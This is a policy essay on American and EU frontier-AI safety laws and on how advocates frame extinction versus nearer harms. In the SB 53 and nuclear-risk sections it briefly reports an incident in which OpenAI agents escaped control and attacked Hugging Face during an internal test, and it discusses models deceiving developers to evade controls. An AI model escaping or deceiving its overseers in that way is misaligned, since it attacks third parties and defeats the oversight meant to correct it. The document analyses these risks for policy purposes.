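State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 came closer than any other American bill to making the 2023 proposals law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version that included a "positive safety determination". A developer could make this determination only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This standard is hard to meet because tests can rarely show that a model lacks a hazardous capability.

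The version that reached the governor had a less strict test. According to the summary in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, a developer could not have released a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Before training a model, the developer would also have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. The attorney general could have held companies liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

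The bill would also have applied to companies that rent out large computer clusters. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describes "know your customer" rules for these companies and a requirement that they be able to cut off a customer who was training an advanced model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

Many people in Silicon Valley fought the bill, as did OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

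In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's design. Covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill's standards did not depend on how people used a model. A large model that only performed basic functions would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

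The second complaint does not address much of the argument for the bill. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails, and a model could escape its developer's control before any customer used it. The first complaint is stronger, but events a year later make it look less decisive than it appears in the message.

### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, turned those recommendations into law. It had no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk, and no Board of Frontier Models.

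Legislators then narrowed it further to meet objections. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists more than a dozen changes, including these:

- Companies would not need independent audits, which an earlier version had required from 2030.
- The strictest duties would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
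- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Companies would send risk assessments of models they use internally to a state office, in confidential summaries, instead of publishing them.
- Some kinds of incident would count only if they caused actual harm.

By September 2025, Anthropic, labor groups and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators made more changes. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

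SB 53 still targets only the biggest models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and it puts its main duties on companies with large revenues. If the neglect of small models had been Newsom's chief concern, he should have found SB 53 just as unacceptable. A defender of Newsom could reply that a disclosure law gives the public less reason to feel falsely secure, and that SB 53 at least requires a yearly review of who should be covered. But the two bills differ most in what they require of companies, and that difference probably changed the outcome.

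SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing. Legislators wrote in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. A large developer must publish such a framework, follow it, and explain how it approaches ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside testers, but the law sets no standard for any of these subjects.

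California can punish an AI company for breaking its own safety rules, but it can't punish the company if those rules are weak. Suppose a company publishes a promise to bring in outside testers only to check whether a model could help make biological weapons. It must keep that promise, and it could be fined for a false statement about keeping it. However, it can stop using outside testers altogether if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

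The state also has no good way to find out whether a company has broken them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An audit would have addressed this weakness. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face the strictest duties.

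The law is still useful because it makes voluntary promises binding, so a company under commercial pressure cannot quietly abandon them. It also gives some protection to employees who report a specific and substantial danger. Audits have also returned in California, through the two laws that Newsom sped up after the Hugging Face attack.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

SB 53 treats extinction as part of a much larger category. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

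- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An earlier version of SB 53 set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators therefore widened the definition of a catastrophe while weakening what companies had to do about one.

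The law's definition covers both an AI takeover that kills everybody and a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment, so a legislator who thinks extinction is absurd can still vote for the law. It leaves out harms that build up gradually, because the harm must come from a single incident. If chatbots contributed to 200 suicides in separate cases, those deaths wouldn't count. Neither would mass unemployment, or a future in which people slowly and peacefully lose their say over what happens, though many researchers would call that future an existential catastrophe.

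The third item on the list still covers loss of control. The findings also mention it as a possible danger, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's legislators borrowed that sentence from the findings but left out all three examples.

SB 53's rules for reporting incidents are narrower than its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

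California's law might not have required OpenAI to report its July incident, the best-known example of the danger behind the law. Most people would call the agents' escape a loss of control, but it caused no known deaths or injuries, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. On a plain reading, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the state only if the agents' behavior counted as deceiving OpenAI and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side of whether it met those conditions.

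### New York and Utah

New York's RAISE Act was originally stronger than SB 53. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have made developers test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the same idea that Newsom had rejected in SB 1047. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes for them to pass in the new year. This procedure is common in New York and gives the governor a great deal of influence over the wording.

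The changes to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of the bill with California's text. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final law has lower fines than earlier drafts and lacks their audits and whistleblower protection.

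The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) obviously copies from California's legislation. Its first finding is that New York is leading the world in AI innovation, and California's first finding is the same claim about California.

New York's law kept some requirements that are stricter than California's. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework. They also need the state's agreement to report internal risks less often than every three months, whereas California lets them choose any reasonable schedule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) also describes a new office in the state's financial regulator with the power to write further rules. That office could matter more than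 anything else in the law, because it can add reporting duties without new legislation.

Utah's HB 286 failed even though Republicans control the state and its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican. Like SB 53, it used a 10^26 threshold and required safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It added a child protection plan for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state house committee supported the bill unanimously, but it died in the state senate.

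HB 286 is an awkward case for advocates who hope to win support for catastrophic-risk rules by combining them with child safety. The bill included a child protection plan, and Trump had said in his December 2025 order that a future federal law should leave child safety to the states, but the bill still failed.

Fiefia opposed the White House and still won his Republican primary in June, unseating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, though many other issues may have decided that race. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

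### The EU's approach

The EU's law demands more of developers than California's or New York's and gives regulators more power. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. Developers must evaluate such models, including by trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), and must reduce the risks they find. California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to explain how they do these things. The European Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and, if necessary, have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market.

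The EU AI Act also defines risk more broadly: systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists four risks for special attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match California's list, but harmful manipulation would be hard to fit into a law with a threshold based on casualties in a single incident.

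The EU's AI Act, however, does not require developers to get a license, pause development or hire outside auditors. Those ideas did badly in both Europe and the United States. The European rules also faced opposition from France, Germany and Italy, which in late 2023 wanted companies that build general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act contains the strongest rules with sponsors from both American parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had published in June. Trahan presented that draft as a response to threats to "our national security, our safety, and our workforce", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

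U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the 50 people and the $1 billion. But it restores much of what the states dropped. The bill has three levels of duties:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
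| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum rules; pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

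The bill also requires companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's July incident would very probably have qualified.

The outside organizations in the last row are called independent verification organizations, and the government would license them rather than licensing the developers. The idea predates this bill by at least seven years. In a 2019 paper, Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies.

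These organizations would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. The answer depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. For example, a new model might save a million lives by speeding up cancer research. An inspector who thought it had a 1% chance of killing everyone would count 80 million expected deaths and reject it, while one who put the chance at one in a million would count 8,000 and approve it. Researchers' estimates differ by even more than that, so the choice of inspector could decide the result. The bill tries to limit this problem by making the organizations show that they are independent of the industry, but independent experts also disagree about the probability.

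If an outside organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model. The process would have several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
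3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only with a new finding that the danger remains.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could bring up to ten years in prison. An order could cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release. Such an order is the closest any of these American measures comes to the pause that researchers discussed in 2023, although it applies to one company's models rather than the whole industry. The bill would also prevent the president and every other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way.

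### What would happen to state laws

The July bill's concession was preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Section 9, which has no end date, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

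The meaning of "new" is unclear here. California's SB 53 was already in force when the sponsors introduced the bill, so the state could argue that the law's duties are not new. Trahan's office named SB 53 as one of the clause's targets, which suggests that the sponsors read the clause differently, and a court might have had to decide.

The June draft would instead have overridden state rules on how companies build AI models, though the override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The override would also have applied to a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft also had whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions none.

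Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel discussion in December that inconsistent rules are particularly costly for small businesses. That may be true of laws on age checks or chatbots, but it is a weak argument for preempting frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

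Opponents worry that Congress will lock in weak rules while the technology changes. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December, though he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

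On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan's office published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

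A federal floor would be better for safety if Congress passed it, but it removes much of the industry's reason to accept the bill. Under the July version, companies would have submitted to audits and emergency orders in exchange for a single set of rules. Under the November version, they would still face the audits and orders, and California could add more requirements.

The bill is unlikely to become law this year. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump.

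### Do good proposals fail because nobody drafts them?

Some advocates think the main problem comes much earlier. By one estimate from 2025, the field of AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, so it produced many more ideas than advocates could explain to legislators. Advocates call the neglected ideas "orphaned policies". One paper recommends the policy and others cite that paper, but nobody drafts a bill or takes one to a legislator's office.

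Several researchers have argued that frontier developers should have to carry insurance, because an insurer would charge careless companies more. A bill would need to specify the minimum coverage, the largest allowed deductible, and which harms the policy could exclude. By 2025, supporters of the idea had still not settled on the minimum coverage.

Anyone drafting a bill has to decide which part of the government will carry it out. Congressional staff who saw one advocacy group's model legislation often asked which department would run the proposed new office. The group had to study how the government was organized, and learned that the federal standards agency was not a regulator and did not want to become one. The group eventually settled on a new office in the Commerce Department, which the FRONTIER Act would also put in charge.

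Legislators are busy, so a finished text has an advantage over a better idea that still needs work. The spread of wording from California's SB 53 supports this. New York copied its definition of catastrophe, the FRONTIER Act copied that definition with small changes, and Utah's bill used the same computing threshold. Whoever writes the first successful law can influence many later ones, which may also copy its flaws.

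The opposing view is that a field should propose many ideas and draft legal text for only a few. Most proposals turn out to be premature or bad, and a paper is an easy way to find that out. Drafting takes skilled people months and can lock in numbers before anyone knows what they should be. Research can also influence a law without containing any legal text. California's working group wrote a report, and Wiener's office turned its recommendations into a bill within months.

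The history of these bills suggests that drafting was not the main obstacle for the best-known proposals. SB 1047 included audits, a shutdown requirement, liability and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and it passed both houses of the legislature before Newsom vetoed it. Drafts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act included audits until legislators removed them under pressure from industry. HB 286 was a complete bill with unanimous support in committee, but a letter from the White House helped stop it. Even the proposal for a general pause now has a text, in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. More advocates might have helped in some of these cases by lobbying rather than drafting.

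The orphan argument is more convincing for less famous ideas, such as insurance and an antitrust waiver that would let AI companies agree on safety standards. Researchers proposed the waiver in 2021, but by 2025 apparently nobody had drafted even a sample letter for the government to sign. In 2026, Amodei included such waivers in a plan for slowing AI development. If officials had agreed then, someone would still have had to draft one from scratch.

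Timing may be the best reason to draft more than seems useful. Nobody can schedule the events that suddenly make legislators want to act, and when one happens, legislators will probably use whatever text already exists. According to Bullock, the debate in Washington changed remarkably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. The tone of Trump administration officials changed most noticeably. The Hugging Face attack then helped bring audits forward in California. For frontier models, the existing text is currently SB 53, which has narrow reporting rules and does not require audits.

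## Should advocates lead with extinction or with nearer harms?

Advocates who want laws against loss of control should usually begin with harms people can already see, then say in the same conversation that they fear much worse. Nearer harms attract more people, but if a campaign never mentions the larger danger, legislators can satisfy it with laws that don't address that danger. Opening with extinction is more candid and has worked with some politicians, but there is little sign that it attracts many people.

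Part of the disagreement is about the audience. An organizer planning a protest needs thousands of people who care enough to turn up, while someone drafting a bill may need only a few legislators who understand why it has to cover unreleased models.

### The case for nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that legislators will not take on a rich industry over an issue that voters rank near the bottom of their priorities. Worries about jobs and children could move AI up that list. Once several groups of voters demand action for different reasons, legislators have an incentive to pass a broad law. The paper's model is environmental policy, where concerns about dirty air, wildlife and energy supplies eventually merged into one cause.

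Evidence on willingness to act favors leading with nearer harms. In March 2026, the British research group Social Change Lab published a randomized experiment in which 3,467 adults read about harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest. Protests and petitions follow a similar pattern. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

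Signing a petition is easier than marching, though, and the Pennsylvanians were opposing a particular project that local officials could stop. People who fear superintelligence can't stop it at a town meeting. Turnout may depend as much on whether people think they can win as on which harm they fear.

A technology founder who took up AI safety in 2026 offers a British precedent for moving from a narrow harm to a broad law. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father publicly blamed the harmful posts that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than posts about self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. The founder thinks public concern for children has kept the law in force despite industry lobbying and a repeal petition with half a million signatures. This is a good example of a law expanding,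 but it expanded to similar harms to people using similar services, and an AI system escaping from a laboratory is much further removed from the original harm.

### Popular laws can miss the danger

A law that voters demand because of one AI harm may do nothing about another. California's new chatbot law limits children's sessions to an hour by default. That rule could protect a lonely teenager, but it wouldn't stop a company's AI agents from breaking into another firm's computers.

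Other rules would serve both aims. For example, a law could require independent experts to test whether each powerful model encourages suicidal users and whether it evades the people in charge of it. The law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

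| Rule | Effect on nearer harms | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Children can use a chatbot for only an hour at a time | Less exposure to harmful conversations | None |
| Data centers pay for the power lines they need | Lower household bills | None |
| Companies test chatbots before release for encouraging suicide | Fewer dangerous products | Little, though testers gain experience |
| Independent experts test powerful models, including unreleased ones, for harmful advice and for evading control | Fewer dangerous products | Could catch a dangerous model early |
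| AI company employees can report serious dangers without losing their jobs | Exposes problems with products | Exposes problems inside the laboratory |

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend rules like the last two. They admit that a campaign about nearer harms could get no further than symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI.

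Some campaigners hope that testing for one danger will lead to testing for others. Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* proposes that companies test chatbots before release, as drugs are tested, for effects such as increasing suicidal thoughts. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, thinks child safety is most likely to break the deadlock in Washington, according to PoweredbyAI's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Once an agency is testing chatbots, Congress could add other tests more easily than it could create a new agency. But somebody would still have to ask for those tests, and testing whether a model can escape takes security experts and access to unreleased systems, which an office for children's safety might never have.

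Laws about nearer harms may also reduce catastrophic risk. Local bans on data centers are about water and power bills, but enough of them might slow the training of dangerous models, whereas California's SB 53, a law about catastrophes, mostly makes companies publish documents. By one count, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. Companies can build elsewhere, so the effect on AI development is probably much smaller than that figure suggests.

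*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, September 2025) makes the most thorough case against relying on public anger. Useful safety policies change as the technology does. A movement formed to limit models trained with more than 10^25 operations, for instance, would already be making an outdated demand. Its members would also have no simple way to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects members to drift toward causes with clearer results, such as jobs or the environment, and expects legislators to offer them AI rules that do little for safety.

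Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, replies in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organized groups that show up will influence how. This is a good reply, and Leicht also wrote before most of the backlash against data centers. Advocates can no longer prevent a popular movement by declining to start one, so they have to decide whether to join it and what to ask of it. The narrow groups Leicht proposes instead may still be useful. Each would speak for particular people, such as artists or young people, and work with safety advocates on individual bills.

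### The case for saying "extinction"

Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who work on AI policy should say plainly what they believe. Listeners notice embarrassment, so an advocate who treats extinction as a shameful idea teaches them to do the same. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests would say nothing bolder than that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official was more worried that superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

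Soares also thinks people become suspicious when a remedy is too small for the danger, because anyone who really expected everyone to die would surely ask for more than annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, to be more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought the softer message had failed, because politicians still saw AI regulation as a way for big companies to keep out competitors.

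Soares admits that both of them took the same events as support for what they already believed. Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered, and that doesn't fit either explanation well. The bill also required much more than annual reports.

As better evidence, Soares cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for comments, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had been willing to do so publicly. Candor seems to have gotten the book a hearing, but it had not yet made it safe for politicians to discuss the subject publicly.

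García Martínez recommends candor with politicians because they talk to each other: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." ControlAI was less direct about its remedy. The statement that more than 100 British politicians signed called only for binding regulation, and García Martínez and her colleagues focused more on prohibiting superintelligence as they learned more. ControlAI therefore also proceeded in stages, but it staged its policies rather than the dangers it described.

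The people who respond well to this approach may be unusual. They include politicians who agreed to a briefing, experts who agreed to read a book, and Manhattan voters who stopped to talk to a canvasser for Alex Bores. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that AI safety advocates are unusual too, and that they expect warnings of mortal danger to move everyone else because such warnings moved them. The caution is fair, but the paper goes too far in suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. In experiments, extinction headlines made a catastrophe seem more plausible to ordinary people.

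Some advocates can be candid without saying that everyone will die. In a reply to Soares, one reader who doesn't believe this suggested saying instead that the threat is real and that society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never heard it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% would mislead people by sounding as certain as the title of Soares's book.

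Another objection is that talk of extinction could lead to violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Transformer replies that decades of dire warnings about climate change have not produced much violence against oil executives, and that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. One attack is not enough to show whether talk of extinction leads to violence, but it is a reason for advocates to condemn violence clearly and give frightened listeners a lawful way to help.

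### When is it explanation, and when is it concealment?

John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Engagious similarly recommends a script that starts with present harms and moves toward catastrophe. Whether this approach is honest depends on what advocates tell the audience before asking for its support.

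Suppose an advocate tells a parents' meeting about a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager, although its developer never wanted it to. The advocate then says that companies are building much more powerful systems with the same weakness, and that some of the people building them fear losing control. The advocate is using the nearer harm to explain the larger one, since both dangers exist partly because engineers cannot reliably control what a model does. Parents are free to accept the first claim and reject the second.

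Suppose an advocate talks to a group of parents only about AI's harms to teenagers, collects their signatures, and later presents the parents to Congress as supporters of a ban on superintelligence. Everything the advocate told them may have been true, but the parents did not know what they were joining. Advocates can test for this by asking whether they would be comfortable with the parents reading the campaign's strategy memo.

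Advocates can leave out extinction without being deceptive. Someone who supports a chatbot law because it would protect children does not have to list every other worry about AI. The omission becomes deceptive when a hidden aim determines what the campaign asks for or how it will use people's support.

The nearer harm also has to be truly connected to the danger it introduces. Power bills are a poor introduction to loss of control, because a data center can raise them even if its AI does what it is told. McCoy tries to connect jobs, surveillance, children and data centers by calling them "symptoms" of unaccountable billionaires gathering power. This is a coherent political argument, but it doesn't address loss of control, since an AI system could escape from a public laboratory as well as a private one.

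Whether advocates lead with extinction or nearer harms affects which remedies people demand. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats protests against data centers as the start of a campaign to tax AI computing and build AI under public control. Either policy might spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but neither would stop a dangerous model from escaping.

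A campaign that is open about wanting to prevent extinction will lose some potential supporters. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some of the industry's opponents dismiss warnings of extinction as hype that helps AI companies. One person who thinks the risk is massively overblown wrote that they would join a movement against the harms AI is already causing, but not one concerned only with extinction. If a campaign hides its aim of preventing extinction, such people may still leave when they discover it, and they may stop trusting the campaign.

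Hiding who organized a campaign is also risky. Leicht credits genuine public opposition with helping to persuade the Senate to drop a ban on state AI laws in 2025. If safety groups had secretly organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake.

### Are campaigners just looking for whatever works?

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. His example is a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, in which messages about extinction did badly and those about warfare and the environment did better. Ng expects the fears these messages create to produce bad laws, and compares them with fear of nuclear power. He says oil companies encouraged that fear, which held back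 nuclear plants and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution from other energy sources.

The charge is partly right. Some campaigners decided that AI was dangerous for one reason and then looked for other reasons that would be more popular. Trippenbach and colleagues are open about this in their paper, but a voter who sees a resulting advertisement about jobs may never learn that its sponsor worries mainly about extinction.

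Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. Health agencies test warnings about smoking, and the warnings are still true. Ng agrees that job losses, children's welfare and AI in warfare deserve serious attention, so a campaigner who learns that these topics are persuasive can still discuss them truthfully. Campaigners become dishonest when they exaggerate or leave out inconvenient facts. For example, Ng points out that some companies blame AI for layoffs when they had simply hired too many people during the pandemic. An honest campaigner would say so, even though counting those layoffs as AI job losses would strengthen the campaign's case.

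Ng judges arguments against AI partly by whether the people making them hold a consistent position or just say whatever is likely to sway the public. This is also a good test for the AI industry, whose largest political fund attacked Bores over his former employer's immigration contracts when it really objected to his plans for regulating AI.

Ng's comparison with nuclear power leaves out the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. Oil companies may have encouraged fear of nuclear plants, but popular fears can be exaggerated and still have a real cause. Advocates and their critics therefore have to argue about the size of each risk as well as each other's motives.

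### Nuclear war and *The Day After*

The movement against nuclear weapons seems to show that a threat to everyone can mobilize the public. In June 1982, hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film as a success that changed both opinion and policy, and credit this largely to living memory of the Second World War.

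Research from the time suggests that *The Day After* changed much less than this. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the film had no measurable effect on which nuclear policies people favored. It did make people think about nuclear war more, but only for a few weeks. People who hadn't watched it were affected too, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself. *Before and after The Day After*, based on national telephone surveys, also found no change in views on nuclear arms and no new antinuclear movement. It did find an unexpected patriotic reaction that helped President Reagan.

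Trippenbach and colleagues cite *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), for which Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households before and after the broadcast. The two researchers thought that reports of opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. But their study also covered salience and people's belief in their own political power, which a film can affect without changing anyone's policy views. Fiske cites earlier reports by the same two researchers among the studies that found no change in policy preferences.

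By 1982, before the film came out, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, according to *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). People had good reasons to be afraid. The United States was increasing its military spending, talks with the Soviet Union were going badly, and one defense official had said that people could survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels to go around" for digging shelters. Catholic bishops and other religious leaders supported a freeze. Nobody doubted that the weapons existed or worked, whereas people still disagree about whether AI could ever kill everyone.

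Lived memory of war is a weak explanation for this support. Fiske reports that support for a freeze differed little by age, though it should have been much higher among older people if memory were the main cause. Younger people were somewhat less willing than older people to accept the use of nuclear weapons. As the Second World War receded, the share of Americans who rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor also rose, from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s, probably because the arsenals had grown.

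People may instead have learned about the danger from photographs and school lessons, which Trippenbach and colleagues also mention. In that case, whether people take a threat seriously depends more on a familiar example than on having survivors in the audience. This is encouraging for advocates who use the Hugging Face incident, although an attack on a company is a far less powerful example than the destruction of a city.

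The public's response to nuclear war in the 1980s was also more like its response to AI today than the marches suggest. Most people told pollsters that nuclear war would be horrific and that they wanted a freeze, but they seldom thought about it and did nothing. In Fiske's review, activists differed from everyone else mainly in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that they could help prevent it. The freeze movement had a single demand that was easy to understand and repeat. People who fear AI have to choose among testing, audits, slower development and a ban, so it may be harder for them to see what their effort would achieve.

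*The Day After* may have had its greatest effect on President Reagan. Craig (2023) reports that Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig credits the film with helping to change Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union. If Craig is right, the film is a better precedent for ControlAI's briefings than for a mass campaign. But Reagan had other reasons to worry that autumn, including a NATO exercise in early November that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a nuclear attack.

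In public, the administration used the film to defend its existing policy. Right after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said the United States kept nuclear weapons only to prevent their use. Freeze activists drew the opposite conclusion from the same film.
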